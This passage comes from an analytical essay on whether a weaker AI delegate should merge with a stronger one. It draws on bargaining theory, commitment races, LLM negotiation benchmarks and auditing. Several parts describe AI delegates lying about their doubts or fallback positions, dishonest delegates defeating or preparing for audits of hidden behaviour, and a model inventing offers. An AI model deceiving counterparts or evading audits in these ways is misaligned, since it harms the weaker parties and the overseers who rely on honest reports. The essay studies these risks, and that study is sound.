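This is largest at y = 37.5. The weak delegate gets a bigger promise than the 35 it would have accepted with full trust, but it values that promise at only 30, so it expects to gain 10 instead of 15. The honest strong delegate keeps 62.5 and gains 12.5 instead of 15, so the doubt leaves both of them worse off.

| Weak side's confidence in the promise | Promised share | Value of the promise to the weak side | What an honest strong side keeps |
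|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 35 | 35 | 65 |
| 90% | 36.1 | 32.5 | 63.9 |
| 80% | 37.5 | 30 | 62.5 |
| 60% | 41.7 | 25 | 58.3 |

If confidence falls far enough, no promise is worth accepting.

Only a dishonest strong delegate gains from the merger while leaving the weak side worse off. It takes all 100 units whether it promised the weak side 35 or 45, so a generous promise is no evidence of honesty. An honest strong delegate ends up with less because the weak side can't tell it from a liar. If the weak side is 80% confident that the delegate is honest, a check that removed all doubt would be worth 5 units to the weak side and 2.5 to an honest delegate. The honest delegate therefore has a reason to help fund its own inspection, though a liar that expects to pass would make the same offer.

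A delegate can also exaggerate its doubt. If the weak delegate is 80% confident but convinces the strong delegate that it is only 60% confident, the promised share rises to 41.7, which the weak delegate privately values at 33.3. This works only if the strong delegate can't read the weak delegate's internal states. The strong delegate can lie too. If it passes off its 50 as 60 when the weak delegate is actually 80% confident, the promised share falls to 32.5, which the weak delegate values at 26.

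### Weights that move towards the better forecaster

The shares so far are fixed at the time of the merger. Some mergers instead change them later, depending on what the successor observes. In the cake example, Critch and Russell showed that two people with different beliefs may both prefer this to a fixed split. Critch's 2017 paper gives the exact rule. A successor that serves two sides is Pareto-optimal if, at every point, it chooses the action that maximises

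w1 · P1 · E1 + w2 · P2 · E2

P1 is the probability the first side's original beliefs assigned to everything the successor has observed since the merger. E1 is the utility the first side would now expect from the action, judged by its own beliefs. P2 and E2 are the same quantities for the second side. A side's effective weight is its starting weight multiplied by a measure of how well it predicted events.

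Suppose the two sides start with equal weights. The strong delegate thinks that sales will rise in any given month with probability 0.9, and the weak one puts this at 0.6. Sales then rise five months in a row. Each rise multiplies the ratio of the weights by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5:

| Months of rising sales | Strong side's effective weight | Weak side's effective weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
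| 2 | 69% | 31% |
| 3 | 77% | 23% |
| 4 | 84% | 16% |
| 5 | 88% | 12% |

The effect on how resources are divided depends on the utility functions. If each side's utility is the logarithm of the resources it has, the successor divides them in proportion to the weights. The weak side would then get 12 of the 100 units, fewer than the 20 it could have kept by not merging.

The weak delegate agreed to the merger because it expected to do well. If sales had risen in three of the five months, as its beliefs suggested, it would have ended with 83% of the weight. Each month in which sales don't rise multiplies the ratio of the strong delegate's weight to the weak delegate's by 0.1/0.4, or one quarter. Critch and Russell compare the arrangement to a bet. Two people may bet $100 on whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959 because each expects to win, even though the answer affects no other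 decision either will make. A successor that refuses to settle such bets leaves both sides with less than they think they could have had.

But the two sides can't both be right, and a more capable delegate will often be the better forecaster. In the cake example, Alice and Bob each expect to average 27 from betting on the colour. If Alice's probabilities are correct, she averages 27 and Bob averages 3, whereas an even split would have given them 20 each. In the sales example, if the strong delegate is right and sales rise in 18 of the first 20 months, the weak side is left with about 1% of the weight.

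Pareto-optimality does not protect the weak side from this. Critch points out that a policy that serves only one side is also Pareto-optimal, because any change would make that side worse off.

The rule again assumes that the two sides have finished comparing beliefs, which Critch calls unrealistic if one side knows that the other has seen evidence it lacks. A weak delegate in that position should learn from the strong one's forecasts. If the two end up with the same beliefs, their weights never change. Critch suggests that a side might give up some weight in exchange for such information. However, a persuasive counterpart could use misleading evidence to talk the weak delegate into a bad bet.

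A simpler protection is to insist on fixed shares. In the cake example, each person loses 7 by their own estimates, but somebody who suspects they are the worse forecaster should put little trust in that estimate. Fixed shares are also easier to verify than shares that depend on five years of predictions.

In the online discussion of how easily AIs might coordinate, a participant raised Critch's result as a complication for mergers. Dai replied that AIs able to merge would use decision procedures that survive merging, so that two agents of one kind combine into a third of the same kind. Dai thought updateless decision theory might already be such a procedure, in which case Critch's argument wouldn't apply to it, but admitted not having thought about it much. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) explains that an agent following this theory picks the best complete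 plan before taking its observations into account, then does whatever the plan prescribes for what it sees.

An updateless successor would never have to revise its weights, but this probably would not help the weak side. Critch's proof first shows that every Pareto-optimal policy maximises a fixed weighted sum of the utilities the two sides expected at the outset. An updateless successor that maximised that sum would apparently follow the same plan as one that revises its weights, and would still favour the strong side after five good months.

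### An agent that others can read can bind itself

The weak delegate has one advantage that comes directly from being easy to read. It can make a commitment that the other side believes.

Suppose the weak delegate rewrites itself so that it will merge only if it gets at least 49 of the 100 units. The strong delegate reads the new code and sees that the commitment is real. The strong delegate can have 51 by agreeing or 50 by refusing, so it agrees if it cares only about its own total. The weak delegate then gets 49 instead of 35.

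The strong delegate could try the same thing by demanding 79, which would leave the weak one with 21, slightly more than its disagreement point. But the strong delegate's power to commit itself is limited, because the weak one can't read it well enough to tell a real commitment from a bluff. If the weak delegate assumes a bluff and insists on 35, the talks fail and the strong delegate loses its gain of 15.

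| Commitment | What the other side does | Strong side gets | Weak side gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Both follow Nash's rule | 65 | 35 |
| Weak side demands 49 | Reads the commitment and agrees | 51 | 49 |
| Strong side demands 79 | Believes it and agrees | 79 | 21 |
| Strong side demands 79 | Assumes a bluff and insists on 35 | 50 | 20 |
| Both make these demands | Neither can back down | 50 | 20 |

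Soares and Fallenstein describe a starker case from Vladimir Slepnev. A human and an AI that can fully simulate her each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives their own number in dollars. Otherwise, both receive nothing. The human reasons that the AI will predict whatever she writes, so she writes 9. The AI predicts this and writes 1, because any higher number would earn it nothing. Soares and Fallenstein find it uncomfortable that the better predictor does worse, and say the human seems to have a kind of "first mover advantage".

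Online commenters on *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* compare the game to Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. One says God would lose at Chicken, because an opponent who has decided not to swerve knows that God will foresee it and swerve. Another says a rock resting on the accelerator would beat any intelligent driver. The objection is that a rock has nothing to lose, so it can't really win either. A more useful suggestion in the thread is that being predictable works like a binding commitment, because it removes options the other player might otherwise have hoped for.

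The human only has to know that the AI predicts well and acts on its predictions in its own interest. She doesn't have to understand how it works, and its predictions don't have to be perfect. In the 100-unit example, suppose the strong delegate reads the weak one's commitment correctly with probability q, and the talks fail otherwise. Demanding 49 then gives the weak delegate an average of 49q + 20(1 − q), which is more than 35 once q exceeds about 52%.

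If the weak delegate has not committed to its terms, it is worse off being readable than opaque. The strong delegate will see that the weak one would accept 21 if it had to, and may offer exactly that. The weak delegate therefore has to bind itself before the inspection. It also has to bind its principal, because its commitment has no effect if the strong delegate expects the principal to overrule it and take 21.

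### When more foresight costs the stronger agent

In a related puzzle in decision theory, called "agent simulates predictor", extra computing power seems to hurt the agent that has it. Gary Drescher first described the puzzle, and Slepnev wrote about it in 2011. It is a variant of Newcomb's problem, in which an agent can take either a closed box alone or both that box and an open one containing $1,000. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and left it empty otherwise.

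In the variant, the agent has much more computing power than the predictor. It simulates the predictor and learns what is in the closed box. Taking both boxes now brings $1,000 more whatever the simulation showed, so the agent takes both. The predictor can't simulate the agent, but it can work out in general terms that an agent like this will take both boxes, so it leaves the closed box empty and the agent gets $1,000. An agent that could not run the simulation, and that predictably took only the closed box, would have got $1 million.

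A comment on *agents that can predict their newcomb predictor* notes that in two formal versions of the puzzle, the powerful agent cannot prove that the predictor's reasoning is consistent. One could argue that the agent is then right to take both boxes, though the commenter still finds the way it reasons worrying.

A weak delegate deciding whether to merge is in much the same position as the predictor. It will hand over its 20 units only if it expects the strong delegate to honour the agreement. The strong delegate can work out the weak one's decision in advance, and once it treats that decision as settled, it gains nothing by being honest. The weak delegate can foresee this without detailed inspection, so it refuses, and the strong one misses out on a gain of 15. The strong delegate would do better if it could bind itself to keep the agreement regardless of what it foresees. But the weak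 delegate would have to be able to check that commitment, which again requires making the strong agent legible.

### How the stronger side can respond

The strong delegate can try to commit first. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues that agents that care only about consequences have a reason to bind themselves as early as possible, since whoever does so first can dictate terms to the rest. An agent moves first in this sense if it commits before learning what the other is committed to, regardless of which of them commits earlier in time. A more capable delegate may well think of this sooner and set minimum terms for all mergers before it has met any counterpart.

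The strong delegate can also commit itself in a way that the weak one can check without reading its mind. For instance, it could sign a public contract to forfeit a deposit of 20 if it ever accepts less than 65. Accepting 51 would then leave it with 31, so the weak delegate's demand for 49 would fail. The strong delegate thus avoids its disadvantage, provided the weak one can verify that the contract is real and has no secret exit.

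If both sides rush to commit, their commitments may clash. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that, before they meet, each resolve to punish bullies. One counts any demand above the Nash solution as bullying. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have hoped for. They go to war when they meet because they disagree about what counts as bullying.

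The two rules can differ by very little. In the plot of land example, suppose neither side gets anything without a deal. Nash's rule picks the mixed plan, worth 7 to the first delegate and 6 to the second. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule picks a lottery with a 1 in 11 chance of the garden and otherwise the mixed plan, worth about 6.4 to each. Two delegates committed to different rules could fail to agree over that 1 in 11 chance and leave the plot empty. Kokotajlo isn't certain that such races will be a serious problem, but he argues that AIs could commit themselves more easily than people can, by changing their code.

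A strong delegate might avoid being pressured if it doesn't simulate the weak one. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025, originally proposed that an AI should not simulate the other side until it has made its own commitment. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. The remaining claim is that the proposal could stop a small overlap between two sides' demands from turning into a disaster. In a merger, not simulating the weak delegate also prevents the strong one from learning what the weak one would accept.

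It could also look and refuse to give in. When the weak delegate demands 49, the strong one gains only 1 by agreeing, while the weak one loses 29 if the strong one refuses. A strong delegate that expects to merge with hundreds of others has even more reason to refuse, since if it gave in, it could lose 14 units each time another delegate copied the trick. Refusing a demand for 49 half the time is enough, because the weak delegate then averages 34.5, slightly less than the 35 it could have had by following Nash's rule.

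Soares and Fallenstein use an example of blackmail to show how such a policy can work. A researcher who can predict an AI considers releasing a virus that would cost them $150 million each unless the AI pays $100 million. An AI that decides after the virus is out will pay, because paying is cheaper, but one that follows the best plan it could have chosen beforehand will refuse. The researcher foresees this refusal and never releases the virus.

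That deterrent works because the researcher can predict the AI. A weak delegate that can't read its counterpart may not know that the counterpart refuses high demands, and may bind itself to 49 anyway. Both sides then get their disagreement points. To deter such demands, the strong delegate must show its policy in a form that a weaker agent can check, such as a public record of deals it has turned down.

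## What tests of unequal AI negotiators have found

Bargaining theory assumes that both delegates calculate correctly and use everything they know. Language models often do neither, so researchers have tested how models of unequal strength bargain. These tests can measure surplus created, which is the total that both sides gain from a deal, and surplus captured, which is the part that one side gets. In the earlier merger of a strong and a weak delegate, the surplus created was the 30 extra units. A weak delegate can benefit from a partner that creates more surplus, but may lose out to one that is only better at capturing it.

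### Prices in a simulated market and a real one

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models buy and sell fifty real products, including electronics, vehicles and property. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the estimated wholesale cost. They bargained only over price, for up to 30 rounds. In a completed deal, any money the buyer saved came from the seller, so the price shows only how they divided the surplus.

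The researchers tested six versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, ranging from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Larger versions won bigger discounts as buyers and gave smaller ones as sellers, whether the Qwen models negotiated with each other or with DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest negotiators in the study.

The seller's model affected the discount more than the buyer's did. The average discount varied by 14.9 percentage points across seller models when GPT-3.5 was the buyer, but by only 2.6 points across buyer models when GPT-3.5 was the seller.

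Zhu and colleagues compared prices across 39 negotiations that every pairing had completed. Relative to the prices that two copies of DeepSeek-R1 agreed on, weaker buyers paid 1.1% to 2.1% more, and weaker sellers received 6.9% to 14.1% less. A seller's loss is much larger as a share of its profit. If its stock cost 80% of the usual price, a price 14.1% lower would cut its profit by about 70%.

Earnings depended on closing deals as well as on price. OpenAI's o3 got the best prices overall but closed fewer deals than average. GPT-4.1 earned the most as a seller, 13.3 times as much as GPT-3.5. Some weak buyers told the seller their budget when it asked, despite instructions to avoid this, and then paid more than the list price. A delegate that revealed the smallest share it would accept in a merger would make the same mistake.

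Anthropic's Project Deal found a similar advantage with real people's belongings. Sellers represented by Claude Opus 4.5, the stronger model, got an average of $2.68 more for the same item than those represented by Claude Haiku 4.5. Buyers represented by Opus paid $2.45 less. The median price was only $12. In two runs, the same person sold the same broken folding bike to the same buyer, for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did.

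The people with the weaker agent apparently did not notice their loss. Participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 means fair to both sides. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other. Without knowing which model had represented them, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku. Anthropic reports that a difference of this size could easily be due to chance.

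This evidence is fairly weak, because a group of 28 is too small to reveal a moderate preference. The fairness scale also runs from unfair to one party to unfair to the other, so complaints from the two sides could cancel out in the average. But an unfair share of a merger would probably be harder to notice than an overpriced bicycle, because a merger has no going rate.

People with Opus also completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. This doesn't show that Opus created more surplus, because the agents were competing for the same goods, and an extra purchase by one may have kept another from buying. The all-Opus run that counted produced 186 deals, while the other three runs averaged about 199, and two of those three included Haiku agents. Weaker agents therefore did not obviously reduce total trade.

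### Creating more and capturing more

When two sides bargain only over price, any price they can both accept creates the same total surplus. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, used a game in which a deal can be inefficient. A buyer and a seller agree on a quantity of goods and a total payment. Only the buyer knows whether to expect sales of about 80 units or about 40, and ordering the wrong quantity wastes money that the two could have shared.

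Researchers ran 9,840 negotiations with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, and compared the results with a Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium. In this equilibrium, each side plays its best strategy given its beliefs, and revises those beliefs correctly after each offer.

In 2,160 of the negotiations, each model bargained with a copy of itself. The strongest models realised 98.9% of the possible surplus, the middle group 96.4% and the weakest 91.0%. In 19.2% of its negotiations, the weakest group agreed to a contract that lost money for one side, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and none for the strongest.

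More capable models created more surplus but took longer. The strongest averaged 3.25 rounds and the weakest 2.75, compared with 1.25 in equilibrium. When Liang and Xu penalized delay, in what they describe as a stress test, the three groups scored almost the same, at 65.3%, 68.0% and 65.4%. For agents that exchange offers in seconds, the figures without that penalty are probably the better guide.

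Liang and Xu conclude that capability governs how much surplus the agents create and patience governs how they divide it. Patience is a number in each agent's instructions that sets how much of a gain's value remains after one round of delay. Their design explains only about 15% of the variation in the buyer's share. Patience accounts for 90% of that explained variation and capability for 8%. The 8% comes from models playing against themselves, so it doesn't measure what happens when one side is more capable than the other.

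A separate test did pair unequal models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and the smaller GPT-5-mini:

| Seller | Buyer | Seller's share of the surplus | Buyer's share of the surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-mini | 58.1% | 41.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5.2 | 47.7% | 52.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5-mini | 64.8% | 35.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 62.1% | 37.9% |

Giving one side the stronger model always raised that side's share, by between 2.7 and 14.4 percentage points. The seller's model again mattered more on average than the buyer's. The unequal pairs realised 96.8% of the possible surplus and the equal pairs 96.1%, a difference that may be due to chance. In this test, the stronger agent took a larger share of the surplus without increasing the total. It did this partly by holding out, as agreement took 0.43 rounds longer when GPT-5.2 sold to GPT-5-mini than when GPT-5-mini sold to GPT-5.2.

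The pattern was less consistent when Liang and Xu paired the three companies' top models with each other. As a seller, Qwen3-Max kept 27.3% of the surplus, while Gemini 3 Pro kept 47.9%. Liang and Xu take this as evidence that a model's bargaining style can outweigh its capability. They may be right, but they ranked models by their place in each company's range, and one company's best model may be less capable than another's.

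Patience made a larger difference than any change of model. In the games between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, buyers got about 67% of the surplus when they were more patient than the seller and about 26% when they were less patient. Even so, the nine models did not exploit patience fully when they played against themselves. Impatient buyers got 40.2%, compared with about 13% in equilibrium. The models' tendency to split the surplus more evenly than theory predicts would help a delegate with a weak bargaining position.

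Liang and Xu point out that a principal can set its agent's patience at any level, regardless of how much delay would hurt the principal. In the experiment, both agents received both figures as facts. Delegates in a merger would have to decide whether to believe each other's figures, and a delegate has the same reason to exaggerate its patience as it has to exaggerate its disagreement point.

### Bargaining with the same simulated opponent

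When two models bargain, one may do well only because the other made mistakes. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, avoid this problem with TERMS-Bench, a test in which every model faces the same simulated counterpart. Each of 13 models bargained 1,800 times, each time over a single price. When a deal was possible, 12 of the models reached agreement more than 93% of the time, so the agreement rate is a poor measure of their skill.

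The main score is the share of the possible surplus that a model captured, counting a failed deal as zero. It equals the rate of agreement multiplied by the model's average share when it agreed. The counterpart's average is whatever remains of the agreed deals:

| Model | Deals closed | Captured by the model | Left for the counterpart | Lost because talks failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 18.9% | 33.3% | 47.8% |
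| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 69.4% | 29.9% | 0.7% |

The counterpart did about as badly against the best bargainer as against the worst. It did much better against Doubao, which nearly always reached a deal but did not push very hard. A weak delegate can therefore gain from a more capable partner if the extra capability mainly prevents failed talks. Once both sides can reliably reach a deal, any further bargaining skill in the partner reduces the weak delegate's share.

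Bargaining skill also did not closely follow a model's general standing. Claude Opus 4.6 did better than its successor, Opus 4.7, and Google's Gemma 4, with only 31 billion parameters, did better than GPT-5.5. A delegate therefore cannot rely on a model's name to judge how well its counterpart bargains.

Small losses can also build up before agents discuss a merger. In an extension of TERMS-Bench, models made a series of deals and had to cover their running costs from the profits. The five strongest models finished with $380 to $443 on average, while GPT-4o-mini finished with about $21 and went bankrupt in half its sessions. The exact figures may be unreliable because there were only a few sessions. But a delegate that keeps losing money in ordinary trade will have smaller reserves when it negotiates a merger.

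### Knowing the other side's wishes

A strong delegate that can tell what a weak one wants could offer it the least it would accept. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, tested whether agents use such knowledge. Two copies of one large Qwen model negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including price, colour and warranty. In some trials, one or both agents received a ranked list of what the other side wanted. The researchers scored each agent's outcome from 0 (no better than walking away) to 1 (its ideal contract).

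When only the seller received the list, the buyer's average score rose from 0.650 to 0.719, while the seller's fell from 0.446 to 0.402. Judging by the reported margins of error, the buyer's gain is fairly clear, but the seller's loss could be due to chance. The combined score rose slightly, so the information seems to have created some surplus, which the uninformed buyer captured. The share of negotiations that ended without a deal also rose, from 13% to 22%.

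The agents' written reasoning usually identified the other side's priorities correctly by the middle of the negotiation. But an informed seller that offered something the buyer wanted often failed to get anything valuable in return. Cosentino and colleagues then made both agents state a concession and a demand before each offer. When both sides were informed, this did not clearly improve efficiency, and failed negotiations rose from 13% to 20%. The final price was much more closely related to the first price that either side named than to how much either side cared about price.

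That experiment varied knowledge and kept capability equal. TERMS-Bench suggests that a more capable agent may make better use of some facts. It gave each model the counterpart's exact price limit, urgency and bargaining stance. This closed the entire gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and the calculated best strategy, but only about 2% of the gap for GPT-4o-mini. A weak delegate therefore has more reason to hide the lowest share it would accept than to hide its tastes, particularly from a strong counterpart.

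Having good alternatives to a deal may not help an agent that doesn't know how to use them. In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) had four small OpenAI models bargain with copies of themselves over a house. The seller would accept no less than $225,000 and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000. In six other versions, they varied each side's alternatives and time pressure. With o4-mini, the median price was $226,300 when the seller had the stronger position and $235,000 when the buyer did, the reverse of what would be expected. With GPT-4.1-nano, it was $235,000 in both cases.

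In the basic version, o4-mini also invented alternative offers 7% of the time, compared with 3% for people in the same negotiation. In a merger, this would amount to lying about a disagreement point.

Shah and colleagues tested only four small models from one company, too few to support their claim that bargaining ability does not improve with better models. The models in the supply-chain study, most of them newer, did respond to a stronger bargaining position, at least when their instructions expressed it as a number. None of these studies deliberately paired models that differed in both capability and alternatives, although a weak delegate in a merger would often face both differences.

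### From a sale to a merger

In the simulations, researchers gave the agents their objectives and scored them only on those. In Project Deal, the objectives came from the interviews with employees. No agent had to find out whether its counterpart had a hidden objective. In the supply-chain game, for example, each agent knew the other's profit formula, and only the level of demand was secret.

The agents also did not have to check whether anyone kept their promises. Software recorded the agreed price or contract, and in Project Deal colleagues met in person to exchange the goods. An agent could lie while negotiating, but it could not accept a deal and then seize everything its partner owned.

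The agents in these tests also stayed independent. An agent that made a poor deal lost some money but kept its other assets and could bargain again. A delegate that merges hands over everything and does so only once, so it can't learn from a bad result and find a better partner. The tests don't show whether a weak agent would recognise a merger it should refuse.

The tests do give a rough idea of how much a weak side might lose through poor bargaining alone. In the earlier merger with 30 extra units, the weak side's share was 35. If a stronger counterpart takes between 2.7% and 14.4% of those extra units from it, as in the GPT-5.2 pairings, the weak side loses between 0.8 and 4.3 units. It would lose all 35 if the successor ignored it. Even a one-in-eight chance of that is an average loss of about 4.4 units, slightly more than the worst of these bargaining losses. The comparison is only illustrative,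 since it applies results from one pair of models to a very different kind of deal.

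## When the weaker agent should refuse to merge, and what it can do instead

A weaker delegate can bargain somewhat badly and still do acceptably well if its partner keeps the deal, but it should not merge if it has much doubt that the partner will. The amount of doubt it can accept depends on what it would hand over and what it could gain.

### The least trust that makes a merger worthwhile

In the merger from the earlier examples, the strong delegate would have 50 units alone, the weak one 20, and the merged agent 100. An honest strong delegate won't promise the weak one more than 50, because it would do better alone if it had to give up more. Let t be the weak delegate's estimate of the chance that it will get its promised share, and suppose it gets nothing otherwise. Even the most generous promise is then worth 50t units on average, and the weak delegate gives up 20 units by merging,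 so it should refuse if t is below 40%.

If W is what the weak delegate hands over and G is the total gain from merging, the threshold is

W / (W + G)

which here is 20/(20 + 30). A delegate with only 2 units to hand over and the same 30 to gain needs a t of just 6%.

Comparing averages overstates the merger's appeal if those 20 units are all the principal has. If her satisfaction grows with the square root of her wealth, so that each extra unit matters less to her than the one before, the threshold is √(20/50), or about 63%.

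### What an imperfect check is worth

Suppose only 30% of strong delegates are honest. A weak delegate that can't tell them apart should refuse them all. But suppose it has an inspection that passes 95% of honest delegates and catches a share d of dishonest ones. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a delegate is honest, given that it passed, is

0.3 × 0.95 / (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × (1 − d))

If d is 50%, then out of 1,000 strong delegates, 285 of the 300 honest ones pass, and so do 350 of the 700 dishonest ones. A delegate that passes is honest with probability 285/635, or 45%, so a merger becomes possible. For this probability to reach 40%, d must be at least about 39%.

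| Share of dishonest delegates caught | Chance that a delegate that passes is honest | Weak side's average gain from having the check |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 34% | 0 |
| 39% | 40% | 0 |
| 50% | 45% | 0.8 |
| 80% | 67% | 2.9 |
| 100% | 100% | 4.3 |

The last column is an average over all counterparts, including those that fail, assuming that the two sides split the gains by Nash's rule after allowing for the weak side's doubt. A check that catches 35% of dishonest delegates adds no value here, because the weak delegate would refuse whatever the result. Above 39%, each additional percentage point of detection adds 0.07 units.

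Two poor checks may be enough when one is not. If each catches 25% of dishonest delegates and their errors are independent, together they catch 44%. Using both also rejects more honest delegates, but a delegate that passes both still has a 41% chance of being honest. The second check adds almost nothing if it misses the same tricks as the first.

The required catch rate rises from 64% if 20% of strong delegates are honest to 84% if only 10% are. The weak delegate can only guess what share are honest. Records of past mergers would help, although the best-hidden betrayals may not appear in them.

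### When dishonest agents prepare for the check

A catch rate measured on today's dishonest delegates may not hold if later ones prepare for the audit. In the AuditBench experiments, auditors found the hidden behaviour 51% of the time in the easiest group of models and 22% of the time in the hardest. With those catch rates in the formula, a delegate that passes has a 45% chance of being honest in the first case and a 34% chance in the second. If unprepared delegates are caught at the first rate and prepared ones at the second, the weaker agent could merge when no dishonest delegate has prepared, but should refuse once about 42% of them have.

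A dishonest delegate would also gain from preparing. If it passes, it ends up with 100 units instead of 50, so raising its chance of passing by 29 percentage points is worth about 14.5 units. These figures are only illustrative, because those auditors were looking for planted behaviours and the 95% pass rate for honest delegates is an assumption.

A deposit can discourage dishonest delegates from applying. Suppose an outside party holds the deposit and keeps it if the delegate fails the inspection. The strong delegate owns 50 units, so it can deposit at most 50. If the inspection catches half of the dishonest delegates, a deposit of 50 makes deceit break even on average, because the delegate is equally likely to gain 50 or lose 50. With a higher catch rate, deceit loses units on average. With a catch rate of 22%, the deposit would have to be about 175 for deceit to break even. Honest delegates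 can lose their deposits too, and one that fails the inspection 5% of the time loses 2.5 units on average with a deposit of 50.

### How dishonest agents drive out honest ones

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) explains how bad used cars, or lemons, can drive good ones off the market. *Private Information, Adverse Selection and Market Failure* (Autor, 2004) gives a simple version. A good car is worth $2,000 to a buyer and $1,600 to its owner, while a lemon is worth $1,000 to a buyer and $800 to its owner. If half the cars are lemons and buyers can't tell which, they will pay at most $1,500, so the owners of good cars keep them and only lemons are sold. This happens whenever lemons make up more than 40% of the cars.

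When there are many grades of quality, the whole market can disappear. In Akerlof's example, buyers value every car at one and a half times what it is worth to its owner, yet no car sells at any price. Each time the price falls, the owners of the best remaining cars withdraw them, which lowers what buyers will pay for the rest.

The same thing can happen to mergers. Suppose there are 100 strong delegates, of which 60 are honest. Of the honest ones, 20 have a disagreement point of 50, 20 have 62 and 20 have 75. Any of them could merge with a weak delegate whose disagreement point is 20, and together they would produce 100, so every honest merger would create a gain. The other 40 are dishonest and always willing to merge, and the weak delegates can't tell these groups apart.

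| Honest and dishonest delegates still willing | Chance that a willing one is honest | Least that a weak delegate will accept | Most that an honest strong delegate can keep | Who leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 and 40 | 60% | 33.3 | 66.7 | Honest delegates with 75 |
| 40 and 40 | 50% | 40 | 60 | Honest delegates with 62 |
| 20 and 40 | 33% | 60 | 40 | Honest delegates with 50 |

The only potential partners left are dishonest, and the weak delegates refuse to merge with them. No weak delegate has lost anything to fraud, but 60 good mergers that would have created 1,060 units in all did not happen. Akerlof argues that the harm from dishonesty must include this lost business as well as what the cheats take. In the table, the honest delegates with the best alternatives leave first. They are probably also among the most capable, so the weak side loses its most useful partners first.

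### Whether honest agents will prove themselves

An honest delegate in this position has good reason to prove its honesty. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, uses the example of a sealed box that can hold 100 apples. The seller can be vague about the number but can't lie. If the label promises at least six apples, buyers should conclude there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. If there is no label, they should assume the box is empty. A seller who understands this states the true number. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, describes the buyers' attitude to missing information as "extreme skepticism".

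If this worked for mergers, the losses in the table would reverse. Some honest delegates would allow inspection, those that didn't would look worse, and the remaining honest ones would then have to allow it too.

Proof may not be worthwhile for some of them, however. In another of Autor's examples, paintings are worth between nothing and $100,000 to their owners and 50% more to buyers. If appraisals are free, every owner gets one. If an appraisal costs $5,000, only owners of paintings worth at least $10,000 to them get one, and the others can't sell. In the merger example, a fully trusted strong delegate gains 15 units if its disagreement point is 50, 9 if it is 62, and 2.5 if it is 75. If a delegate has to give up 10 units to make itself legible before bargaining starts, only those with a disagreement point of 50 will do it.

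Proof also has to be possible, and dishonest delegates must be unable to imitate it. In Milgrom's model, the seller can hide data but can't misreport them, and the buyer notices when something is missing. A large capability gap threatens both conditions, because the strong delegate may be able to look legible when it isn't, and may withhold records that the weak delegate never knew existed. Grossman adds that the claim has to be precise enough for a third party to check. A doctor can prove where he trained, but "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world" is too vague. "I will treat your principal fairly" is also too vague.

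A delegate's silence should count against it more when more honest delegates could have proved their honesty. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* considers a seller whose tests are sometimes inconclusive. He keeps quiet if they show that the goods are poor, and buyers can't distinguish him from a seller who learned nothing. Suppose 30 of 100 strong delegates are honest, but only a fifth of those can prove it. The silent group then contains 24 honest delegates and 70 dishonest ones, so a silent delegate has a 26% chance of being honest, only slightly below the original 30%. If nine tenths of the honest ones could prove it, that chance would be 4%. Since present methods often fail to reveal a model's objective, a weak delegate shouldn't yet treat silence as strong evidence of dishonesty.

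Grossman suggests using a warranty when nobody can verify quality directly. A car buyer can't judge how well a manufacturer built the engine but can see when it breaks down, so the seller's warranty covers breakdowns. A strong delegate could similarly guarantee that the weak side's principal will receive at least 3 units a year for ten years, whatever the successor's objective turns out to be. But the money behind the guarantee has to be kept where the successor can't reach it, and somebody has to be able to make the guarantor pay.

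### Promises that nobody can enforce

A deal can fail even if neither side has any secrets. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives two main reasons why rational states fight, even though war is costly and some settlement would leave both sides better off. States have private information about their strength and resolve and an incentive to misrepresent it. They may also be unable to commit to keeping a settlement, even when they understand each other's motives perfectly.

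Dai illustrates the commitment problem with two countries, A and B. Both know that A would win a war with probability 0.9 and that the war would cost each of them $1 trillion. They could avoid that cost by rolling a ten-sided die, with A taking over B on nine of the ten faces. But if nobody can enforce the result, A can still go to war after losing the roll, which would raise B's overall chance of being conquered to 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 99%. B could instead surrender in return for compensation for its 10% chance of winning, but A would then control everything in B and could take the compensation back.

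A weak delegate that has handed over its assets is in the same position as B after the surrender. The strong delegate doesn't need to seize anything openly. Suppose the merged business still needs the weak delegate's cooperation to reach 100 units, and the strong delegate reopens the bargaining once it controls the assets. The strong delegate now has 70 to fall back on and the weak one has nothing, so under Nash's rule the weak delegate gets 15, which is less than the 20 it started with.

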